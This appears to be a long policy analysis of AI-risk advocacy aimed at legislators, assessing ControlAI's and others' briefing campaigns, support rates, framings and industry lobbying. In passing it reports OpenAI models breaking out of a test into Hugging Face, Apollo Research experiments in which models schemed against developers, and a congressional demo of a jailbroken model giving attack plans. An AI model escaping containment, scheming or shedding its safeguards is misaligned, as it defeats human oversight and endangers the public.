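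Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, as were offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Congress has plenty of staff, and most of its members had little experience of AI law, so a similar email might do well there. The first finding complicates the case for briefing allies, because the offices most willing to read about AI may be new to it, even though those most willing to sign something already agree.

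Research on other audiences gives no reason to choose between facts and stories either. 50CAN describes an experiment by Krupnikov and Levine in which a healthcare charity wrote to 7,731 potential donors. A paragraph of evidence and a paragraph about one uninsured person both raised donations. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, Senninger and Seeberg offered more than 6,000 political candidates in Denmark a tailored report and found that statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, while news coverage and a rival party's attention to the problem drew less.

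A briefer has time for one of each. Finding a true story about the risk in question is harder. There are many about misuse, and for loss of control there is now the case of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. A story about superintelligence can only be a scenario. Schiff and Schiff used stories about real events, so their result doesn't support bringing fictional ones.

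### Calls from voters and district polls

In experiments, voters have had the strongest effects on legislators' votes. Bergan found that an email campaign by supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire increased votes for it. In a later trial by Bergan and Cole, the Michigan phone calls mentioned earlier raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points. Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of opinion data alone. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

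The New Mexico trial suggests that legislators will follow voters if they are told what voters think, and the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues suggests that congressional aides need to be told too. But New Mexico's legislators are unpaid and had few staff, and they were about to vote on a simple question about money. Members of Congress have pollsters and party leaders, and no vote on frontier AI is imminent. Opinion data also moves legislators towards their voters' views, whatever those views are. In a district that wants AI data centres and the jobs that come with them, a campaign for a pause that paid for this data and presented it would strengthen its opponents.

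Senior congressional aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that their offices log every call, letter and email from voters in a database, sorted by issue and position. The tallies go into recommendations on how to vote, and some offices review them each week when they set priorities. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that offices also seek out stakeholders' opinions. A campaign that an aide already knows as a source on AI may therefore get a call before the office takes a position.

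Who calls an office may matter as well. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators' agendas follow the priorities of politically engaged party supporters more closely than those of other constituents. If the same is true in Congress, a Republican office would give more weight to a few active local Republicans who worry about AI than to a larger number of people with no party ties.

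Most AI-risk groups would struggle to find them. CREDO had about 3.5 million members when it recruited a dozen people in each district. A smaller group needs a larger share of its members to take part, and how it asks them makes a difference. In an experiment by Han that 50CAN also describes, a healthcare organisation phoned its members about an event. Of those who got a standard call, 1.4 per cent turned up, compared with 11 per cent of those whose caller mentioned their past involvement and asked how to improve the events. By law, charities that use the spending test for lobbying may spend at most a quarter of their lobbying allowance on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

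### Live demonstrations

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed session on "jailbroken" AI, meaning models without their safeguards. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre let members type in their own questions. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, reports that the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The researchers had also asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of American independence. The model with its safeguards in place refused, while the one whose refusal mechanism had been disabled gave step-by-step instructions.

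Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters after the session that what he had seen was "very scary". He said AI needed guardrails and that Congress and the executive branch should work with industry to keep children safe. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity, called the session frightening and said Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Axios reported that members felt a new urgency about regulating AI because of the session.

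Pfluger's reaction shows that the demonstration held his attention and that he was willing to say so on the record within minutes, which puts him on the public-mention rung of the ladder. It doesn't show that the session changed his mind. He had chosen to attend, and reporters could quote only members who stopped to talk. To test for a change, a researcher would have to read what he had said about AI before April, then check months later whether he had signed a bill, asked a question or gone back to other subjects. Members who missed the session because of a scheduling conflict would make a reasonable comparison group, if anyone had recorded who they were.

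His remarks also don't commit him to much. A member who wants guardrails and cooperation with industry could support mandatory testing or a voluntary code. Neither would deal with the models he had just seen, because someone had already removed their safeguards. To prevent that, Congress would have to consider whether companies may release powerful models in a form that anyone can download and alter, a much more divisive question. A briefer who plans a demonstration should decide beforehand which policy it supports and tell the members before they leave.

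The session was better evidence of what the models would say than of what they could help someone do. Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado said that a model had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but Nickel's report mentions no check on whether such answers would have worked. An opponent could tell the same members that much of this is on the internet anyway. Also entering the question into a search engine would have taken a minute and shown how much the AI added.

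Three months later, two House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, prepared to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither was among the four members whose reactions Nickel quoted. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in. That disclosure is a more obvious prompt for the bill than a session in April.

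Briefers cannot safely demonstrate a loss of control in a congressional office, so they show recordings. García Martínez uses a two-minute video by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, about experiments in which models schemed against their developers' intentions. She recommends first explaining how such systems work. Otherwise people tend to assume that a model must be conscious or evil to scheme, and argue about that instead.

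### The pitch and the request

Advice on what to say in the meeting comes from practitioners, who have tried it many times but without a comparison group. García Martínez gives the most detailed advice, which concerns British parliamentarians.

She opens by quoting the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hands the legislator the list of signatories. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She waits for the legislator to read the names before explaining why these people are worried. If she opened with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, the legislator would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group.

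Some legislators reply that the executives are exaggerating to attract investment. She answers by pointing to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were prepared to give up valuable shares to criticise their companies. Experimental evidence supports preferring people who speak against their own interest, though it comes from the general public. In another study that 50CAN describes, Berinsky tested ways of correcting the rumour that the Affordable Care Act would create "death panels". Support for the law was 51 per cent among people who had not read the rumour and 42 per cent among those who had. When a Republican corrected the rumour, support recovered to 48 per cent, but when a Democrat did, it fell to 37. With a Republican office that has heard too much from Silicon Valley, it might be better to start by citing a retired general or a conservative economist than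 Sam Altman, if one has said something suitable.

After the names, the campaign makes plain comparisons. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so the campaign argues that AI should be no different. García Martínez warns that the conversation can drift into a discussion of bridges. A more serious weakness is that no equivalent test exists for superintelligence, so a legislator could accept the comparison and still not know what to require. Some Republicans also think that drug regulation is too slow, and for them the drug comparison works against the campaign.

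Another of García Martínez's favourite lines is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data and don't write its abilities line by line. She likes it because a legislator can repeat it. Members who support a campaign will have to explain why to a journalist or a constituent, and a week later they may be unable to reconstruct a detailed argument that convinced them in the meeting. A line that is easy to repeat matters even more in Congress, because the aide has to repeat the argument to a senior colleague before the member hears it. Briefers should also leave something on paper. García Martínez brings recent newspaper articles, and legislators often ask to keep them.

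Every meeting should end with a request. García Martínez asked parliamentarians to sign a public statement, and credits the clear request for much of the support she got. In Congress, the request should be one the person in the meeting can act on. A legislative assistant can recommend that the member cosponsor the FRONTIER Act, or pass on two questions for a hearing next week, but can't do anything with an appeal to take AI risk seriously. If no existing bill fits, the briefer may need to bring draft text, which a charity has to count as lobbying.

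García Martínez also asks each legislator to suggest a colleague who might be interested, and she keeps writing to people who don't reply. She says nobody has been angry about it and some have thanked her. CREDO also followed up on its emails, sending a reminder after three working days, but gave up after that. Kalla and Broockman thought phone calls would probably have secured more meetings.

### Extinction or security

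Campaigners disagree most about whether to talk openly about human extinction or only about dangers Congress already understands, such as cyberattacks, terrorism and Chinese theft of American models.

García Martínez argues for openness, partly because a briefer who believes that AI could kill everyone but talks only about cyberattacks is hiding the main point from the person who most needs to hear it. She also thinks openness works. Some lawmakers signed ControlAI's strongly worded statement, although people had told the group at the start that none would. Orpheus later regretted being so cautious with congressional aides.

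Openness also produces a clearer public position. A member who has publicly accepted that superintelligence could cause extinction has accepted a reason to stop it. A campaign that argues from security can instead win support for building it, because a member who fears Chinese hackers may conclude that America should build it first. Representative Dusty Johnson's questions in June 2025 went in roughly that direction.

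The case for a security framing is that an aide can check the claims and the member can act on them at once. Several committees already handle security, but none is responsible for preventing human extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security staff a classified briefing on their new cyber-capable models in April 2026, and Anthropic described its own as part of regular briefings on national security. Companies like these would get meetings on any subject, but their choice suggests what they expect staff to make time for. A security framing also makes it easier for the two parties to cooperate. The Kill Switch Act, which responds to an AI break-in, has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor.

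It also leaves room for members' own worries. At the House roundtable that month, one member was alarmed that federal workers might put sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about AI-generated pornography, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Representative John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces use lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusions. That is a fear about losing control of a machine, and a briefer could start from it without mentioning extinction, though McGuire might well decide that the solution is to make AI weapons more obedient.

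No experiment has tested the two framings on members of Congress. Schiff and Schiff's result mildly supports the view that framing matters less than campaigners think, but neither of their frames came close to raising extinction. In a study that 50CAN also reports, Levine and Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph about the threat to their health or their food made people more concerned but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13 to 15 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to people holding on to their time and money when they feel threatened. Legislators don't have to give up either to cosponsor a bill, so the effect on them could be smaller.

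The bill often determines whether a briefer has to discuss superintelligence. Nobody can ask an office to cosponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act without discussing it. A briefer can argue for incident reporting or audits using only break-ins and cyberattacks, and most offices would find that enough. But an aide who is thinking of recommending the bill will probably look up the organisation behind the meeting. If its website is about extinction and the briefer never mentioned extinction, the aide will wonder what else the briefer left out.

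## What the AI-risk briefing campaigns did and what their figures show

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of private AI-risk briefings, so most of the direct evidence comes from the people who gave them. Orpheus described the 2023 meetings in Congress in some detail. ControlAI, the group García Martínez worked for, has published running totals since it began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its British figures include a support rate.

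### The 2023 meetings in Congress

Orpheus got the 50 to 70 meetings through an email to congressional aides. Many aides replied, but Orpheus doesn't say how many received the email, so readers can't calculate what share of offices accepted. Even if every meeting had been with a different office, 70 meetings would have reached only 13 per cent of Congress.

In about one office in ten (five to seven offices), the aide said the member was very interested in AI and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in somebody else's. Orpheus also counted about four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. Aides introduced Orpheus to two members of Congress, and some sent drafts their offices were working on.

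The one-in-ten figure is closer to a baseline than an effect, because the aides were describing interest that their offices already had. In mid-2023, roughly a tenth of the offices willing to talk about AI risk were considering legislation before the visitor had said much. The evidence from the four aides is ambiguous in the same way, because some of them may have been worried about extinction for years. Orpheus thought that most of the trip's value lay in finding these people and getting to know them, which is different from persuading them.

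For the rest, Orpheus claimed only that most aides thought a bit more about AI risk afterwards and moved it up their office's internal list of AI priorities. It reports no cosponsorship, speech or vote that followed from a meeting, so the 2023 round's highest reported result on the ladder of outcomes is follow-up questions from aides. The meetings may still have had later effects, since a friendly aide might help with a bill years afterwards, but nobody has published a case of this.

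The timing also helped. Orpheus doubted that so many aides would have replied to an email about any other subject, because AI was suddenly important and few of them knew much about it. In a later review of the same account, Orpheus wrote that most offices now accept that AI matters for national security. Merely telling them so adds little, and Orpheus advised bringing a clear explanation of a specific threat and draft text. A campaign that starts in 2027 should therefore not expect its emails to get the response they got in 2023.

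### ControlAI in the United Kingdom

ControlAI started with no contacts in the British Parliament. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three, or about 23 people, signed the campaign's statement.

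ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, who posts online as Andrea, later reported more than 110 British supporters and a support rate of about one in two (Andrea, 2026). The fullest breakdown is in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They declare this conflict of interest, and they took many of their figures from ControlAI. They report that by 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings.

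The rate of one in two is 48.5 per cent, and it covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. It excludes people who signed by email, or in person before the meeting began, which is a more careful rule than most campaigns use. The 125 signatures and the 48.5 per cent therefore describe different groups. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different parliamentarian who had not yet signed, about 78 of them signed afterwards, and the other 47 or so signatories were not converted at a meeting.

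The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could have happened because people briefed later were more likely to sign, or because some early refusers changed their minds. If no early refusers did, about 60 per cent of the 90 or so people briefed after May 2025 must have signed. The pitch may have improved, and a list with 100 names is more reassuring to sign than a list with ten. But a parliamentarian whom ControlAI briefed in February 2025 had three months to sign before the first count and fifteen before the second, so the rate would tend to rise even if later briefings were no better than early ones. ControlAI could separate the two explanations by reporting, for each quarter's meetings, how many people signed within, say, 60 days.

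The choice of denominator changes the result much more than any of this:

| What is divided by what | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories by meetings held | 125 ÷ 160 | 78% |
| People who signed after a meeting by people not already supporting | lgonza's rate | 48.5% |
| Westminster signatories by members of both houses | 93 ÷ about 1,400 | 6–7% |
| All signatories by members of all the legislatures | 125 ÷ about 1,680 | 7% |

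The first rate is wrong for any purpose because it counts signatures that the meetings didn't produce. The last two come closest to a rate per legislator approached. Andrea writes that ControlAI began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. If that is literally true, about one in fourteen of them has signed. García Martínez remembers starting with parliamentarians known to be interested in AI and widening the search later, so the number approached may be somewhat smaller.

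lgonza puts the share of all parliamentarians at 8.9 per cent, which seems to be a slip. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the two Westminster houses, but 125 signatories include the 32 from elsewhere. Either the 32 should come out of the top of the fraction or their colleagues should go into the bottom.

### What the signatories agreed to

The people who sign ControlAI's British statement note that Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the UK to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

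The statement's strongest claim, about extinction, is therefore one that signatories attribute to other people. Most of them presumably take it seriously, since they signed the statement. But they ask for regulation that the government had already promised, while ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. A Labour MP can sign to give ministers a friendly reminder of that promise, and a Conservative can sign to complain that it was broken. The 125 signatures are real public positions and a much stronger response than a polite thank-you, but signing the statement does not amount to endorsing a ban.

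Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI also tracks a more demanding measure, the number of public declarations in which an individual lawmaker refers explicitly to extinction risk from AI or to preventing artificial superintelligence (ASI). A declaration counts only if ControlAI had personally briefed the lawmaker first. The British total was 21 in spring 2026. Even if each declaration came from a different lawmaker, about 13 per cent of those briefed made one, roughly a quarter of the support rate.

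This is a good measure because lawmakers have to choose their own words, but a statement made after a briefing was not necessarily made because of it. Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, offers an easy way to check. It is searchable by speaker and keyword, and García Martínez already uses it to prepare for meetings. Somebody could look up what the same lawmakers said about superintelligence in the year before they met ControlAI, and what similar lawmakers who never met it said over the same months. If the briefed lawmakers had said almost nothing beforehand and the others said little, the 21 declarations would look much more like an effect of the briefings.

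ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group also "sparked" two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords in January 2026. lgonza says in one place that ControlAI spearheaded the debates and in another only that they followed its work. To judge whether ControlAI sparked the debates, a reader would need to know who asked for each one and whether that peer had met ControlAI beforehand. ControlAI probably has both facts in its files.

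The evidence is better for an amendment that a cross-party group of MPs proposed to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause of one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May, and it is some way from becoming law, since backbenchers can propose amendments freely and most fail. Still, lgonza identifies the MP, the text and who helped to write it, which is more detail than is available for any other claim in the British record. ControlAI's help also resembles a legislative subsidy, since it supplied labour to an MP who already supported its campaign. There is no record of whether a briefing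 had persuaded him to support it.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, won over 87 MPs in about a year. lgonza considers Zero Hour, a climate campaign, the closest equivalent and says it ran at half ControlAI's speed.

These comparisons mix different kinds of legislator. The Westminster signatories divide almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 125 are MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour gained 192 MPs in five and a half years, also 35 a year, so the AI campaign matched its rate rather than doubling it. The People's Pledge was more than twice as fast as either. Zero Hour may have gained MPs faster at the start than its average over five years suggests, but the climate was a much more familiar subject than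 superintelligence, so matching that average is a respectable result. No comparison of this kind can show how many MPs would have signed without a briefing.

### Hearings in Canada

In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, according to Miotti and colleagues. lgonza later put the total at 100 in nine months. ControlAI says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included three people from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, and a former OpenAI researcher.

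A hearing is a more substantial result than a signature in one respect, because a committee has to spend time on it that could go to other subjects. But the attention theory also predicts hearings, and they can happen without anybody changing their view. ControlAI probably influenced the hearings themselves, since committees don't usually hear from three employees of a small foreign group by chance. The witness list doesn't show that ControlAI caused the hearings to take place. To judge that, one would want to know which committee members had met the group before voting to hold them.

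ControlAI has not released a support rate for Canada. Unlike the United States and Britain, Canada requires registered lobbyists to file public monthly reports of their arranged conversations with members of parliament. Miotti and colleagues say that their employee held more of these meetings in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate. An independent researcher could compare the dates of those meetings with what each member later said in parliament, without data from ControlAI.

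### ControlAI in the United States

ControlAI has briefed Congress since mid-2025. Miotti and colleagues report that it met 18 members in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices, which took about one employee five months. lgonza gives the same totals but says the work took 1.2 employees nine months. ControlAI uses this record to plan a larger campaign, and believes 18 advocates would have the capacity to meet every member within three to six months. At the pace Miotti and colleagues report, 18 advocates would need about eight months to meet all 535 members. At lgonza's pace, they would need about a year and a half. Both estimates would be longer if the remaining members were less willing to meet than the first 18.

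By mid-2026, ControlAI's page on its American work gave the total as "over 100 US members of Congress and staff" in one place and as "100+ briefings" in another. The first figure counts people and the second counts meetings, and four aides can attend a single briefing. It is also unclear whether the 18 members' own offices are among the 90. If they are, ControlAI had reached about 17 per cent of Congress, and if not, about 20 per cent. Either way, one or two people briefed many offices in a short time.

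Neither the page nor the longer reports give the number of American legislators who took a public position after a briefing. ControlAI's British figures show that it can track this. It may have had no American cases to count yet, or it may not want to expose members before they are ready. The reason is unclear, so the American rate can't be assumed to resemble the British one.

One indication of the briefings' effect comes from outside the campaigns. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to propose one. A less famous member may have done so earlier. But ControlAI had been briefing Congress for about a year by then, and its briefings had evidently not produced a well-known supporter of a ban, its main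 demand, before Sanders's announcement.

Several members then backed a ban within weeks. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bills on 23 and 24 September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was an original House sponsor, and she later said that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

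Ansari is the most interesting of the three because she has an earlier record for comparison. At the House roundtable in April 2026, she spoke about AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy demand and its effect on the climate, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Five months later she was sponsoring a ban on superintelligence. Her remarks at one roundtable are weak evidence of what she thought, and she may already have been worried about superintelligence in April. But her public position did change, and no one can show that Dusty Johnson's did.

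Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on the risks of AI in early September. AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* confirmed that he hosted colleagues and experts the week before he introduced his bill. Sanders and Casar had already announced their plans on 3 September, so the briefing can't explain their decision, but it might explain why a later sponsor joined. However, nobody has published a list of who attended, and there was also alarming news about AI every few days in September. No published account connects any of the sponsors to a meeting with ControlAI.

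ControlAI could quickly answer part of this question. Both bills have public, dated lists of cosponsors, and ControlAI knows which offices it has briefed and when. It could report how many briefed and unbriefed offices have signed on, without naming any of them. Selection bias would still affect the comparison, but the American campaign would have its first support rate.

The group also endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, alongside the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The endorsement is not evidence that the group won over the bill's sponsors. Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, two years before ControlAI started work in Washington. Orpheus helped write that statement and considered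 it more than a hundred times as valuable as many other projects. Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, would be the better person for a campaign to ask about what changes minds.

### Why British results may not carry over to Congress

About 46 of the signatories sit in the House of Lords. Its members are not elected, so they can sign a statement about extinction without considering how voters or donors will react. Congress has no equivalent group. About 7 per cent of elected MPs have signed. The same share of the House of Representatives would be about 31 members, which would be a good start for a bill but is far below "one in two".

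ControlAI also asks more of American legislators. A backbench MP who signs a cross-party statement that isn't tied to a bill gives up almost nothing, because the government controls most of what Parliament passes. In the US, ControlAI asks legislators for a global prohibition, and a representative who cosponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act endorses a pause on advanced AI development, a new federal department and prison terms of up to 20 years. Even a perfect briefing should win fewer signatures for those measures than for a statement.

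British parliamentarians also usually attend the meetings themselves and may learn a lot in 45 minutes. In Congress, ControlAI has mostly met aides, who must still persuade the member, and the British figures don't measure how often aides succeed.

The evidence is mixed on whether the opposing lobby is weaker in Britain, as people often claim. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and at the science and technology department industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Britain doesn't publish whom ordinary MPs meet, but several MPs and aides told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them. Companies probably concentrate on ministers because ministers make the decisions, which leaves backbenchers easier to reach. Ordinary members of Congress write and amend bills, so companies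 have more reason to visit them.

Campaign spending is a clearer difference between Britain and the United States. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours the industry, opened its midterm spending with a seven-figure advertising campaign covering one race in Texas and one in New York. The New York advertisement attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator known for supporting AI safety rules. British law caps spending in each constituency at a small fraction of that amount. An American member considering signing has to think about whether the signature will appear in an advertisement, and briefings cannot remove that worry.

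ControlAI's own figures allow a rough test of how well British results apply in the United States. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to parliamentarians, and the group estimates that these produced between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Its American supporters have sent more than 195,000 messages. At the British rate, these alone would have brought in about 100 to 200 members of Congress, but nothing like that has happened. The comparison is crude, because the American messages asked for a ban, and one member of Congress may receive hundreds of near-identical copies. Applying the one-in-two rate to Congress would ignore these same differences.

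The Canadian work suggests that ControlAI can get meetings and hearings in another country with a single employee. But Canada's parliament works much like Britain's, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work in Congress.

### What other groups have published

The other organisations that brief Congress on AI risk have released less information that researchers could use. Outsiders see the AI Policy Network's work mostly through testimony and endorsements. The remarks by Jill Tokuda and Dusty Johnson that Transformer quoted were responses to Mark Beall's testimony in June 2025, so they aren't evidence of what the group's private briefings achieved.

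The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sent its chief executive to testify in the Canadian hearings. The book's website collects quotations from worried elected officials. These give a rough count of the officials who spoke up, but not the share who did, because nobody lists the officials who read the book or took a meeting and then said nothing.

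The advocacy group Encode reports on petitions, including one that asked Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts not to cosponsor a bill that would override state AI laws. More than 3,800 voters in the state had signed the petition when the organisers announced it. It is very hard to tell whether such a request worked, because most members never cosponsor any given bill. If Trahan didn't cosponsor this one, the petition would look successful whether or not she had heard of it. The organisers would need evidence that she had been about to cosponsor the bill.

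The Future of Life Institute held a public assembly in Washington in mid-September 2026. The scheduled speakers listed in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) included Senators Sanders, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn and Representatives Don Beyer and Bill Foster. Casar also spoke. Agreeing to appear at such an event is public and easy to count, and it carries more political risk than a polite meeting, but it is weak evidence of which policies a politician supports. Sanders called for a ban in his speech, but Blackburn could speak at the same event while wanting quite different laws. Most of these members probably took part because they already cared about the subject.

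Orpheus was already complaining in 2023 that it was hard to judge anybody's record in AI policy, partly because some of the work is secret and partly because good relationships may or may not lead to anything. Orpheus asked groups to be more open about both their wins and their losses. ControlAI has disclosed more about its wins than most, but reports of losses remain scarce. None of these organisations has published how many legislators refused its request outright or how many offices stopped replying.

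### Whether the willing listeners chose themselves

A support rate of one in two may overstate the effect of the briefings, because people who accept a meeting about AI risk may have been likely to sign anyway. ControlAI can answer this objection better than most campaigns could.

Miotti and colleagues say that in most of their 300 or more meetings, the lawmaker had never had extinction risk explained to them or heard of the Center for AI Safety's statement. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. Lawmakers who didn't know of the danger can hardly have held a firm view about it. The campaign's definition already leaves out anyone who supported it beforehand. lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from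 AI before ControlAI began, which suggests that the baseline was close to zero.

The early results also support ControlAI's case. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, and ControlAI then wrote to everyone else. The support rate rose over that period, whereas it should have fallen if selection explained it.

This argument probably rules out the simplest form of the objection, that ControlAI merely collected the signatures of people who already shared its view. But selection could occur without any prior belief about superintelligence, because parliamentarians who distrust technology companies, sign many statements or like meeting campaigners are more likely both to accept the invitation and to sign. The near-zero baseline is also weaker evidence than it seems, because British parliamentarians had no such statement to sign before ControlAI wrote one.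 The proper baseline is the number who would have signed if ControlAI had sent them the statement without meeting them.

The campaign partly measured that by accident. About 47 of the 125 signatories were not converted at a meeting. lgonza attributes five to ten supporters to constituents' emails, so about 40 must have signed in reply to ControlAI's own message, at a colleague's suggestion or just before a meeting began. Those 47 equal about 3 per cent of the roughly 1,520 parliamentarians whom ControlAI had not briefed. That is too low a baseline for people who accept meetings, because they are more interested than people who don't. The right baseline is between 3 and 48.5 per cent, and the published numbers are not enough to narrow it further.

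Selection would have to be very strong to explain these figures by itself. Suppose the briefings changed nobody's mind, and all 125 signatories would have signed after an email. Of those signatories, 78 took a meeting first, or 62 per cent, compared with 82 of the other 1,555 or so parliamentarians, or about 5 per cent. Future signatories would therefore have to have been about twelve times as likely as everybody else to accept the invitation. Selection alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference, though it is possible because the invitation and the statement are about the same unusual subject. The British briefings probably produced a fair number of signatures that an email would not have, but well below one for every two parliamentarians briefed.

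ControlAI probably has the data to produce better figures. Miotti and colleagues describe their method as a sales funnel and tell new employees to raise the conversion rate from each step to the next, which requires knowing how many people they emailed, how many replied and how many signed. They add that with numbers this clear there is "no danger" of employees fooling themselves about their progress. The numbers do show whether signatures increased, but employees can still easily misjudge why. ControlAI could still brief the several hundred remaining US offices in random order, which would show how many members back a ban without a meeting.

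## Opposing lobbyists and positions that do not last

An aide who hears a briefing on loss of control may hear the opposite case from a trade association the same week. ControlAI's support rate doesn't show how many of its signatories would sign again a year later, after meeting with opposing lobbyists.

### The companies' own briefings

Industry lobbyists also describe their work as education. Craig Albright is the top lobbyist at The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, he calls teaching Congress about AI "the primary thing that we do" and says his side is "pushing on an open door". Academics told the Associated Press that this approach gives companies an edge over impartial policy groups, according to Sludge (2026).

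OpenAI and Anthropic have good access to Congress. In April 2026, both companies gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security staff. A committee aide told Axios that the two sessions covered the companies' new models, the danger to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had also briefed several House and Senate committees and the White House that week. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, was also hosting private roundtables with technology executives. Advocacy groups whose staff have no security clearance can't attend classified sessions or find out afterwards which claims they would need to rebut.

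However, these companies are not always opponents. The April sessions were about dangers from the companies' own products and may have made staff more eager to regulate. A campaign should record what each company wants from each bill, because a company may support audits but oppose shutdown powers.

Disclosure filings give a rough idea of the scale of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people who lobbied on AI in 2023. More than 500 organisations lobbied on it in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier and almost twice as many as in 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Lobbying spending reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each set new highs in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg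 Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The 2025 total is about $243,000 for every voting member of Congress, though some of it probably went on lobbying the administration.

The total overstates the opposition to safety rules. "Every client has AI embedded now," the head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government, so the total can include companies seeking government contracts as well as those fighting mandatory audits. The simplest way to learn who else has briefed an aide is to ask the aide.

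### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political action committees spent heavily on AI in the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, got much of its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules and got half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

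Public First, which wanted stricter rules, spent more than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

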